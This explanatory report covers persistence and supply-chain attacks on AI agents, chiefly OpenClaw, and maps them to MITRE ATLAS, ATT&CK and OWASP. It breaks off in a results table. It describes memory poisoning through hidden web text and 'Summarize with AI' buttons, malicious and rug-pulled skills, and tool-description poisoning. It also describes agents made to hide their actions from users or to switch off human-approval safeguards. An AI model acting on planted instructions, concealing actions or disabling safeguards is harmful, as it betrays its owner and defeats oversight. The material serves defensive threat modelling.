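# Threat Modelling for Persistence and Supply-Chain Compromise of AI Agents

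## How AI agents keep state, and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it run commands, read files or send messages on its owner's behalf. Many agents also keep things from one day to the next, including notes about the owner, add-ons written by strangers, files of standing instructions and scheduled jobs. An attacker who alters any of these can keep steering the agent long after the first intrusion. Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance who might attack a system, by what route and to what end, and for agents it has to start with how they work and what they keep.

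### The working loop

Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a control loop around a model. A program combines the user's message, the conversation so far, any standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. The program runs any requested tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer.

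The model retains nothing between calls. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, it has no access to the user's history unless the program puts that history in the context. So whoever controls a file that the program loads into the context on every call can influence every decision the agent makes.

The context also combines text from different sources, such as the owner's request, an instruction file and a web page, in a single stream. The model has to infer which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) gives white text on a web page and comments in the page's source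 code as hiding places. Zheng, Tan and Lin stress that the attack needs no software flaw, only a model that follows instructions written in ordinary language.

### OpenClaw

Much of the public evidence on attacks of this kind concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot in November 2025. According to Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), it went viral in late January 2026, changed its name twice within days (the first time after a trademark complaint from Anthropic) and had more than 200,000 GitHub stars by mid-February. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, attributes its popularity to local file access, integration with messaging apps, long-term memory and extensions such as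 skills.

A skill is an installable package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. OpenClaw's users find many of their skills on ClawHub, its public registry. A registry is a site from which people install skills, plugins or tools. According to Beardslee, ClawHub had 5,705 skills on February 7, 2026, with no code signing or formal review. ClawHub added automated scanning after researchers published findings about malicious skills that month, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

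### What outlasts a session

A session is one continuous conversation with its own context. When the session ends, that context disappears, but four other kinds of state persist. In OpenClaw, they work roughly as follows.

| Kind of state | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it back | Does a restart clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The owner, the agent, a background job, any program with access to the files | Long-term files at the start of a session; older notes when the agent searches for them | No |
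| Installed skills and tools | The owner; the agent, where the set-up allows it; the publisher, when the owner installs an update | A short list of skills at the start of a session; the full instructions when a task needs them | No |
| Configuration and instruction files | The owner; the agent, if its tools reach the files | Instruction files at the start of a session; settings at start-up or in a new session | No, and a restart may put the change into effect |
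| Scheduled tasks | The owner; the agent, through its scheduling tool | When the set time comes | No |

The last column is the same in every row because all four are stored on disk. Other designs are possible. In Nous Research's Hermes agent, a recurring "heartbeat" instruction cannot carry over after the user resets the conversation, according to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

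OpenClaw's memory consists of plain text files, and its *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state". One file holds long-term facts, another holds the owner's preferences, and dated files hold daily notes. A background process called dreaming promotes notes that have proved useful to the long-term file. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* explains that scanning cannot reliably catch poisoned facts, so the system labels each memory by origin and bars anything labelled untrusted from promotion, however often the agent recalls it.

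That defence helps, but it has gaps. By default, OpenClaw's instructions let the agent review and update both long-term files without asking, within certain access rules. *Memory architecture* also acknowledges that the software does not track where content came from within an owner's turn. If the owner asks for a summary of a web page, the text that the agent derives from the page gets the owner's label. Yet in the same document's example of a poisoning attempt, such a summary is labelled untrusted, and it is hard to see how both can be true when the owner asked for the summary. *Memory overview* describes another safeguard, which keeps long-term files recorded as untrusted out of the automatic context, but this can only help when the software has detected the untrusted content.

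Skills are simpler. Each is a folder containing a file of instructions, and OpenClaw puts the name, description and location of every eligible skill into the model's prompt. By default it watches the folders, so edits to a skill take effect on the agent's next turn. A skill in the owner's workspace, the folder where the agent works, overrides a built-in skill of the same name. A plugin, off by default, lets the agent write its own skills. OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

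Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to outside tools and data. An MCP server lists each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model takes in the description as trusted context. A malicious description can therefore steer the agent even if the tool's code is harmless.

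Instruction files set out how the agent should behave, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* says the main ones load in every session. The agent also runs an optional start-up checklist whenever OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, starts. If an attacker has edited that checklist, a restart sets off the attack. *Memory architecture* names humans as the only writers of instruction files, but the files sit in the same workspace that the agent's file tools use, so without further restrictions nothing seems to enforce this rule. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments by Tan and others in which attackers planted lasting backdoors in the workspace over several steps. The attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that were highly resistant to single-turn prompt injection.

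OpenClaw stores scheduled tasks in a database, and its *How automations work* states that they survive restarts. When the agent proposes scheduling a repeated request, it describes the job in plain words and waits for the owner to confirm. Reminders tied to an event rather than a time expire by default after 90 days or three uses, but few other kinds of agent state expire automatically.

### A web page read on Monday

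In a hypothetical attack, an office manager asks her agent on Monday to compare two courier firms from their websites. An attacker has hidden text for AI agents in one of the sites, with an instruction to always send copies of this customer's shipping documents to a certain email address. The program fetches the page and adds it to the context. The model writes a sensible comparison, but it also calls a tool that saves the instruction to long-term memory as a customer preference. The manager reads the comparison and closes the session.

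Nothing happens until Friday, when she opens a new session and asks the agent to send out the week's shipping documents. The program loads the memory file, where the note now looks like one of her own standing instructions, and the agent sends a copy of everything to the attacker, who has done nothing since Monday. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes attacks through persistent memory as "stateful, delayed-execution attacks". Planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores for later sessions is called memory poisoning.

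Whether this would work on a current copy of OpenClaw depends on where the note was saved. A note in the long-term file under the owner's label would have loaded automatically, while one in the daily notes under an untrusted label would probably have done nothing on Friday unless the agent searched for it.

If she notices the stray copies on Friday afternoon, ending the session discards the context but leaves the file, which the next session reads again. Blocking the courier's website is too late because the instruction is already saved in that file. Replacing the model does not help much either, because the note was never in the model. A more cautious model might have ignored the hidden text on Monday, but by Friday the instruction comes from the agent's own memory, where there is less reason to doubt it than on a stranger's website.

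OpenClaw has a command for forgetting everything that came from a chosen session, and it is more thorough than most users would be by hand. However, OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* lists many things the command can miss: the original transcripts, the agent's direct edits to files, paraphrases, backups, and the memories of other agents. Monday's note was a direct edit. Copies can also spread between products, since OpenClaw can import memory files from the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code. Restoring a backup works only if it predates the poisoning, and the manager would have to work out that the poisoning happened on Monday. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises owners to reinstall regularly and to rebuild at the first sign of odd behaviour, because an attacker's hold may consist only of subtle configuration changes. It also recommends backing up the workspace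 to make rebuilding quick, but a backup from Wednesday would restore the note too.

### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model is a structured account of what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, how they could do it, and what the owner has decided to trust without checking. A trust boundary is a point in the system where data or commands arrive from a party that the system should not trust by default, so the system should check them there.

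OpenClaw's *Security trust model* is a compact example. It allows one trust boundary per Gateway, with a single owner or a team whose members trust each other inside and everyone else outside. Anyone who can modify the Gateway's files or settings counts as a trusted operator. The developers tell owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume throughout that the model "can be manipulated". They accept prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the report shows that the attacker also got past a policy, a login or a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach).

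For a tool that serves one person on one machine, this is a defensible place to set the boundary. But the agent works inside the boundary and regularly reads material from outside it. Once a web page has induced the agent to write to a memory or settings file, that file contains a stranger's words where the system expects the owner's. The developers recognise this for memory, where they call the write path "the security boundary". For settings, they tried to enforce a similar boundary between model and operator, but at one point fell short. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, they maintained a list of protected settings by hand, and it didn't keep up as the software grew. A manipulated model with access to the owner's configuration tool could then save lasting, unsafe changes.

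In security, persistence means an attacker's hold on a system continues after the end of a session, a restart or a fix should have removed it. On an ordinary computer this often involves a hidden program, but Microsoft describes persistence on an agent as more often a scheduled run, an altered task or a tool with permanent approval.

Supply-chain compromise means reaching a victim through a component the victim obtains from someone else. Zheng and colleagues note that victims introduce the threat themselves through routine installation. Microsoft extends the term to two supply chains, one of untrusted code and one of untrusted instructions, which meet in the agent's loop. This wider definition has some merit for agents, but it would make every web page a supplier. Under the narrower definition, a skill from ClawHub is a component, while the courier's website is a case of indirect prompt injection.

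MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues of attacker behaviour, lists getting into a system and staying there as separate goals. An installed skill can serve both. Microsoft outlines an attack in which someone publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, and a developer, or the agent itself, installs it. The skill gives the attacker access to stored credentials and to the files that shape future runs. The attacker then acts through ordinary, authorised channels and changes the configuration to keep control. Even without changing the configuration, the attacker would have a foothold, because the skill stays in its folder and the agent loads it again in the next session. Uninstalling the skill deletes the folder, but not anything the skill has already written into memory, settings or the schedule.

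## What the frameworks say about persistence and supply chains

Most security teams start a threat model from a published framework and check their own system against it. MITRE publishes two that are relevant to AI agents. ATT&CK catalogues attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit community that writes guidance on software security, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for agents. The office manager's poisoned note closely matches an ATLAS entry. Its nearest match in ATT&CK is probably tampering with stored data, and in OWASP's list it falls into a broad category that also includes poisoned document stores.

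### How ATT&CK is built

MITRE compiles ATT&CK from real attacks. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) explains that ATT&CK has separate matrices for company systems, mobile devices and industrial control systems. The company matrix, called Enterprise, covers Windows, macOS, Linux, cloud services and containers, which is where agents run.

A matrix is a table in which each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as Initial Access (getting in), Execution (getting code to run), Persistence (keeping access) or Exfiltration (taking data out). Each column lists techniques, which are numbered ways of reaching that goal. Some techniques have sub-techniques, marked by a suffix. For example, T1565 is Data Manipulation, and T1565.001 is the manipulation of stored data.

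One ATT&CK technique can serve several tactics. In Scheduled Task/Job (T1053), an attacker uses the operating system's timer to start a program. MITRE has long listed it under Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation (gaining wider permissions), since the timer both starts the program and keeps restarting it. Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), tampering with a product before it reaches the victim, comes under Initial Access. Software Extensions (T1176), under Persistence, covers malicious add-ons for browsers and programming editors, and is probably ATT&CK's closest match for a malicious skill. MITRE wrote all three for ordinary software, but they apply equally to a computer that runs an agent.

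MITRE also links techniques to the groups and software known to have used them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK came out on October 13, 2026, and its Enterprise matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns. Defenders can use these records to set priorities. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) put a technique in its most urgent tier if at least ten entities had used it, or at least six if ATT&CK listed no more than two kinds of data for detecting it. Such counts are harder to make for attacks on agents because the record of those attacks is still short.

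Major versions appear each April and October. The smaller releases in between mostly correct typos and data, according to MITRE's *Version History*, so a kind of attack that first appears in November usually won't have an entry until April.

AI came into ATT&CK largely as something attackers use. Version 19, released in April 2026, added a campaign that SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, describes as AI-orchestrated. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also lists an entry on attackers querying public AI services among that version's changes. Version 20 also covers AI as a target. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions to the Enterprise matrix, including prompt injection. The security writer 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also lists data theft through AI agents.

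Prompt injection gets an attacker's instructions carried out and data theft extracts information, but neither is a way to keep access to a system. MITRE's summary of ATT&CK version 20 mentions no Persistence entry specific to agents, so anyone describing a poisoned memory file in ATT&CK's terms will probably have to use a general entry. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), which studies attacks on an agent's own memory, instruction and configuration files, matches them to general entries for file operations such as stored data manipulation, file deletion and changed permissions. The fit is loose because ATT&CK lists Stored Data Manipulation under Impact, its tactic for damage. A defender who looks up that entry will read about falsified records and may not consider that the attacker could still have access.

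### The end of Defense Evasion

For years, ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic covered avoiding detection and getting round security controls. In version 19, released on April 28, 2026, MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Roughly, Stealth is hiding from defences that still work, and Defense Impairment is breaking them. The split raised the number of Enterprise tactics from 14 in the previous version (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 15.

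Some technique numbers changed too. Hermes Codex, a third-party analysis, reports that MITRE merged Impair Defenses (T1562) into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and warns companies to update any detection rules tied to the old number. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, published in July 2026, still cites T1562, a small slip that shows why it helps to give the ATT&CK version with the number.

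The distinction is useful for agents. An attacker who tells an agent not to report its actions is hiding, and to notice this the owner needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as network logs. An attacker who switches off the setting that makes the agent ask permission has broken a control, and the owner can find that by comparing the settings with a known good copy. ATLAS had not adopted the split by May 2026. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide to that month's release, still lists a single Defense Evasion tactic, so a team using both catalogues has to translate between them.

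### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE created with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched under the present name in 2021. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, and its IDs begin with "AML". MITRE draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. This standard of evidence is lower than ATT&CK's, but it probably has to be for a young technology, because if MITRE had waited for real attacks, ATLAS would have had little to offer the first people who installed agents.

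CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics in the May 2026 release of ATLAS, 14 of them from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how much access an attacker has to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it. These two matter most for attacks on models, such as copying one by sending it many queries. An attacker who tampers with an agent's memory or skills mostly has older goals, and the relevant ATLAS entries are largely under tactics familiar to ATT&CK users.

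ATLAS and ATT&CK are less closely linked at the level of techniques. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* found explicit cross-references in ATLAS for 33 ATT&CK techniques. It matched the rest of the 333 techniques it studied by tactic alone, and presents those matches as its own inferences, not MITRE's.

In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity label to each technique, giving the level of evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

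- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The ATLAS label describes the evidence for a technique, but it is easy to misread as a measure of danger or frequency. A single incident is enough for "realized", and that incident may have involved a very different system from the reader's. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, lists prompt injection as realized, from which the owner of a home agent can conclude only that it has been used against some system. The label is more informative for a sub-technique or a newer entry, because fewer kinds of incident could qualify.

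Each case study in MITRE ATLAS breaks a documented attack into steps and matches every step to a technique. In one of the older ones, Microsoft's own red team attacked an internal model that decided which requests for cloud resources to approve. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. This was a red-team exercise on a real system, so it only partly fits CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as "real attacks on real systems". ATLAS also includes demonstrations, and PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS marks two early studies about OpenClaw as "exercise". The number of case studies is therefore not a count of criminal attacks.

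### From 66 techniques to 101

ATLAS has grown quickly, as the table below shows. The first row comes from MITRE, the second from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* (which takes it from MITRE's change log), the third from CyberDefenders, and the fourth from Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
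| November 2025 (version 5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (version 2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |
| August 12, 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | not given |

If the last two rows are both right, MITRE spent the summer dividing existing techniques more finely and added few new ones, or none.

MITRE brought agents into the framework with its September 2025 release, which listed fifteen new techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents or the data stores they draw on. It developed the agent-focused ones with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Four of the fifteen describe ways an attacker can keep influence over an agent: context poisoning, its two sub-techniques, and modified configuration. Most of the others deal with finding out how an agent is set up, stealing credentials from it and getting data out through its tools, and none of the fifteen covers the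 supply chain.

Entries for poisoned agent tools came later, and OpenClaw seems to have influenced them. MITRE's definition of publishing a poisoned tool gives "OpenClaw Hub" as an example of where to do so, so MITRE must have written that wording after the project took its present name in early 2026. In February the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders might therefore gain the most by blocking. Vectra AI reports that an ATLAS update the same month added more techniques for agents.

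*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the project behind much of this work. Sixteen companies contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and the project helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and added a maturity filter to the website.

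Monthly releases quickly make any count outdated. *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies prompt injection attacks, used release 2026.08, accessed on September 2. At that pace, three more releases would have followed by the start of December 2026, and MITRE may have reworded or split some of the entries described here since August.

### The entries about staying

MITRE reproduces many ATLAS definitions in D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defensive measures, but without the maturity labels. Several of these definitions depend on *LLM Prompt Injection* (T0051), which covers input that makes a model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions. An attacker can type the input directly or hide it in content that the model reads. The input can also be triggered later by a user's action or a system event. MITRE notes that the effects can last throughout an interactive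 session.

*SoK* instead divides the same attacks by how the attacker words the injected text, which gives six classes and 34 techniques. It deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model. ATLAS's approach is more useful for persistence, because an owner mainly needs to know where the instruction came from and where it is now. *SoK* itself notes that most disclosed incidents combine plain wording with a delivery trick.

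MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (T0080) describes how an attacker can make an injection last by manipulating the context an agent's model works from, so that the agent's behaviour changes persistently. It has two sub-techniques. In Memory (T0080.000), the attacker gets the model to add instructions or preferences to its stored memory, which is what the courier's website did to the office manager's agent. In Thread, the attacker plants an instruction in a conversation, and the program sends it back to the model with every later message.

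Memory poisoning and thread poisoning share a number but differ in how long they persist. A poisoned memory carries over into new conversations, while a poisoned thread lasts only as long as the thread does. If a user opens a new chat for each task, the thread lasts minutes, which hardly counts as persistence. In a team channel that stays open for months, the instruction could survive many restarts.

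MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (T0081) covers changes to an agent's configuration files, including its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), its knowledge sources and the settings of connected tools. It also covers disabling safeguards, such as a requirement for human approval. MITRE notes that these changes last "beyond the life of a single agent" and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

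The line between context and configuration isn't always clear. OpenClaw's instruction files, for example, are stored on disk like settings, but their text goes into the model's context. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* classifies attacks on instruction files as context poisoning and reserves T0081 for configuration files proper. Since MITRE explicitly includes changes to the system prompt in T0081, another analyst could reasonably classify the same attack there. The owner would clean up the same file either way. The ambiguity matters more when comparing how often each technique occurs, because two teams could record identical incidents under different technique numbers.

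MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (T0110) lists persistence as the attacker's aim. The attacker compromises a harmless tool that the agent already has, whether built in or reached through MCP. The attacker may change the tool's parameters or description, add hidden logic, or redirect its output. A changed description may be the hardest of these to notice, since the code still passes inspection. The poisoned tool may then silently send out data or run unauthorised commands.

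MITRE's "AI Agent" entry (T0108) describes how an attacker with a lasting hold on an agent can use it for command and control, the channel for sending orders to a compromised machine. This channel traditionally needs a malicious program on the machine to receive the orders, but the victim's own agent can do this instead, since it can often already run commands and reach the internet. The attacker redirects the agent with a prompt injection, and the agent then fetches and carries out further orders. MITRE lists T0080 and T0081 as ways to keep that control, and adds that the attacker may tell the agent not to report its actions to the user. A full description of such an attack therefore needs at least two technique numbers, one for the orders and one for the method of keeping control.

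### The entries about getting in through a component

AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) is the broad ATLAS entry for attacks that reach a victim through an externally sourced part of an AI system, such as a model, dataset or software. It corresponds to Supply Chain Compromise in ATT&CK. The ATLAS entries for agents divide the attack into stages.

The attacker first has to put the component where people will find it. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (T0104) covers publishing the tool to a code-sharing site such as GitHub, a package registry, a registry made for agent tools, or a remote server that agents connect to. MITRE warns that some of these registries may be largely unregulated. The definition names OpenClaw's registry, which mainly holds skills, so MITRE evidently counts a skill as a tool, even one that is only a page of instructions.

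A poisoned tool does no harm until someone uses it. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (T0011.002) covers that use. The victim invokes the tool while working with an agent, and the tool carries out a prompt injection or makes the agent call other tools. ATLAS lists this as a sub-technique of User Execution, which covers attacks that depend on an action by the victim. That category is a slightly odd fit for agents, since the person may have asked only for a weather forecast and the agent chose the tool.

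In MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* (T0109), an attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then pushes a malicious update. The attack works because people examine a component most closely when deciding whether to use it. MITRE also mentions a companion technique, Reputation Inflation, for gaining users' trust beforehand.

A rug pull on an installed tool is also similar to tool poisoning, since in both a harmless tool becomes malicious after the agent already has it. The rug pull entry describes how the change arrives, through the publisher's own update, while the tool poisoning entry describes the result and doesn't specify who made the change. An attacker who edits a tool on the victim's machine has therefore poisoned it without a rug pull. When a publisher releases a malicious update to its own tool, both entries seem to apply.

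The table gives each entry's goal as its definition implies it.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080), through Memory or Thread | Plants instructions in the agent's memory or in a continuing conversation | Persistence |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Changes settings, the system prompt or knowledge sources, or switches off safeguards | Persistence |
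| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) | Alters a harmless tool that the agent already has | Persistence |
| AI Agent (T0108) | Sends orders through the victim's own agent | Command and Control |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) | Reaches the victim through an AI component from elsewhere | Initial Access |
| Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0104) | Puts a malicious tool where people will find it | Resource Development (preparing an attack) |
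| Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0011.002) | Relies on the victim to invoke the tool | Execution |
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109) | Makes a trusted component malicious through an update | Initial Access |

ATLAS can change maturity labels in any monthly release, so the filter on its website is the place to check them. The two OpenClaw exercises alone would justify the label "demonstrated" for the techniques they used, which included planting lasting instructions and publishing a poisoned skill. The label "realized" requires that a real attacker has used the technique.

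Suppose someone publishes a calendar skill that secretly adds a line to the agent's memory file. Uploading the skill is T0104, the owner installing it is T0010, and its first use is T0011.002. The line in memory is T0080.000. If that line tells the agent to check a certain web page for instructions every morning, T0108 applies as well. Each technique corresponds to a different point where the owner could have stopped the attack. Removing the skill addresses only the first three, because the line stays in memory.

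### OWASP's ranked list

OWASP released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on December 9, 2025. Its entry on Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers third-party agents, tools, models, prompts and other components that are malicious or have been tampered with. OWASP emphasizes components that an agent loads while it is running, because checks before installation don't cover them. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers attacks that corrupt information the agent stores or retrieves, so that its later reasoning or tool use goes wrong. This information includes conversation summaries and searchable document stores as well as memory files. OWASP classifies an injection that only diverts the agent from its present task as Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) instead.

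OWASP's ten ranked categories help a developer or manager decide what to worry about first, and they are few enough to remember, but they don't break an attack into steps. The calendar skill would fall under both ASI04 and ASI06, and those labels would not show whether the attacker got in through a new skill or an update to an old one. ATLAS can make that distinction, but its catalogue of 101 techniques gives an owner little help in deciding where to start.

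The ranking is also partly a judgement about what could happen. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models put prompt injection first again in August 2026, although there had been few incidents. Ranking risks this way is reasonable when the technology is new and many attacks probably go unreported, but it means that a high rank is not evidence that an attack is common. The label "realized" in ATLAS is not evidence of that either, and neither framework reports how often attacks occur.

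Broad categories do stay useful for longer. OWASP published its agent list about seven weeks before OpenClaw went viral, and its ASI04 category already covered malicious skills in a public registry. MITRE's entry for publishing a poisoned tool is more specific, but its current wording was written after OpenClaw went viral.

OWASP has also published an earlier set of agent threats, and *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* uses categories from it such as Memory Poisoning and Tool Misuse. Their IDs begin with T, as do those of MITRE's techniques, so readers who see a bare "T1" in a security report may need to check which framework it comes from.

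### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, published a threat-modelling method called MAESTRO in 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, data operations, the agent framework (the software that runs the working loop), the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of other agents and marketplaces. The analyst lists threats to each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers. The calendar skill comes in from the ecosystem, runs in the agent framework and leaves its line in the data layer, so a team that reviews each layer separately could easily miss it. MAESTRO has no numbered techniques or case studies to compare an attack with, so it doesn't replace a catalogue. An analyst could use it to work out where an agent keeps state and who can write to it, then turn to ATLAS for the techniques that apply at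 each point.

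## Poisoned memory: assistants made to remember an attacker's instructions

The best-documented use of memory poisoning outside a laboratory is commercial. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button gives the reader a summary, but also instructs the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

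### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

The button is a link to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt, so one click opens the assistant with the company's text already entered. That text combines a request for the summary the reader wanted with an instruction to treat the company as an authority from now on, or to recommend it in future conversations. The most aggressive examples included whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store.

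Microsoft's security researchers found the prompts by reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. They counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools for adding such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

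These figures count only attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored anything. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The number of companies doing this was probably higher than the report found, because the researchers looked only at email and the buttons are mostly on web pages. The report is good evidence that ordinary businesses tried the technique, but much weaker evidence that it worked.

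Microsoft compares the practice to adware. A bias towards one brand of invoicing software is a nuisance, but several prompts came from health and finance sites, where bad advice does more harm. Many of the sites also have comment sections, and an assistant that remembers a site as trustworthy may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

### From reading to acting

Memory poisoning takes four steps. The assistant reads text written by an outsider, something writes an entry to memory, a later session retrieves the entry, and the model acts on it. The attack fails if any step fails, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which steps it covers.

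Microsoft's case is unusual in its first step, because the prompt behind a button arrives as the user's own message. The office manager's agent found the courier's instruction inside a web page, so software could, at least in principle, tell it apart from her own request. A rule that the assistant may store only what the user asks it to store would not block the button's prompt, because the software receives it as a request from the user.

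Success at the second step depends partly on what writes the memory. In some products, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of attack on both designs, hiding the instruction in a document. With GPT-5.5, the false memory was stored in 99.8% of trials when the model managed its own memory and 75.0% when a separate program did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 64.2% and 13.6%.

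Products also differ in whether they put every stored memory into the context or select the few that best match the current request. In products that select, an attacker who can guess what the user will ask about can word the false memory so that it is chosen. Once in the context, the false memory looks like a preference or background information, and the model can follow it while still appearing to do what the user wanted.

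The gap between the second and third steps makes the attack hard to catch in testing. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 34 distinct attacks on memory or searchable document stores, 31 of which took effect only when the agent later retrieved the planted content. A tester who examines a single conversation could therefore see only a correct summary.

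### Planted experiences

All the prompts that Microsoft found contained some version of "remember this", which a filter can look for. Other attacks plant no instruction. Some agents keep records of finished tasks and consult similar ones as worked examples. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records that present an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a data check, as a proven method, so that the agent would copy it.

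Srivastava and He tested this on a data-analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open-source framework for software work, running on GPT-4o. They put 10 poisoned records into a store with 100 harmless ones and asked 12 ordinary questions about tasks such as cleaning data and writing reports. For each question, the agent searched the store once by shared words and once by similar meaning, then combined the closest matches. It retrieved 48 records in total, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. Poisoned records made up 9% of the store, so they came up about five times as often as they would have by chance.

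The 47.9% figure is a share of retrieved records, not the rate at which the agent misbehaved. Srivastava and He describe that misbehaviour but don't measure how often it happens. They wrote both the records and the test questions. They also assume an agent that runs code it finds in documentation, which would expose it to worse attacks than memory poisoning. In the experiment, that code built the whole memory store, including the harmless records.

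A false example in memory contains no command for a filter to detect. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites a scheme with six classes of memory poisoning, only one of which is explicit commands. The others include conditional commands, false facts that fit the agent's rules, and false precedents like those in *MemoryGraft*. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters which check entries as the agent writes them did much worse against attacks that went beyond direct falsehoods. Its harder cases included poison spread over several entries and poison that stayed dormant until the right context came up.

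### How often the whole attack works

Pulipaka and colleagues also provide the most complete measurements of every stage. They paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories to make 700 test cases, which they ran on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. In 500 cases the false memory was meant to change what the assistant said or believed, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what the assistant did with its tools. They then opened new sessions without the document and gave the assistant some tasks related to the planted memory and some unrelated to it. The tool-using tasks ran in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

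The table gives the range across the six models. The "use" rows count only sessions where the assistant retrieved the memory, while the end-to-end rows cover the whole attack, including the first write.

| What the researchers measured | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
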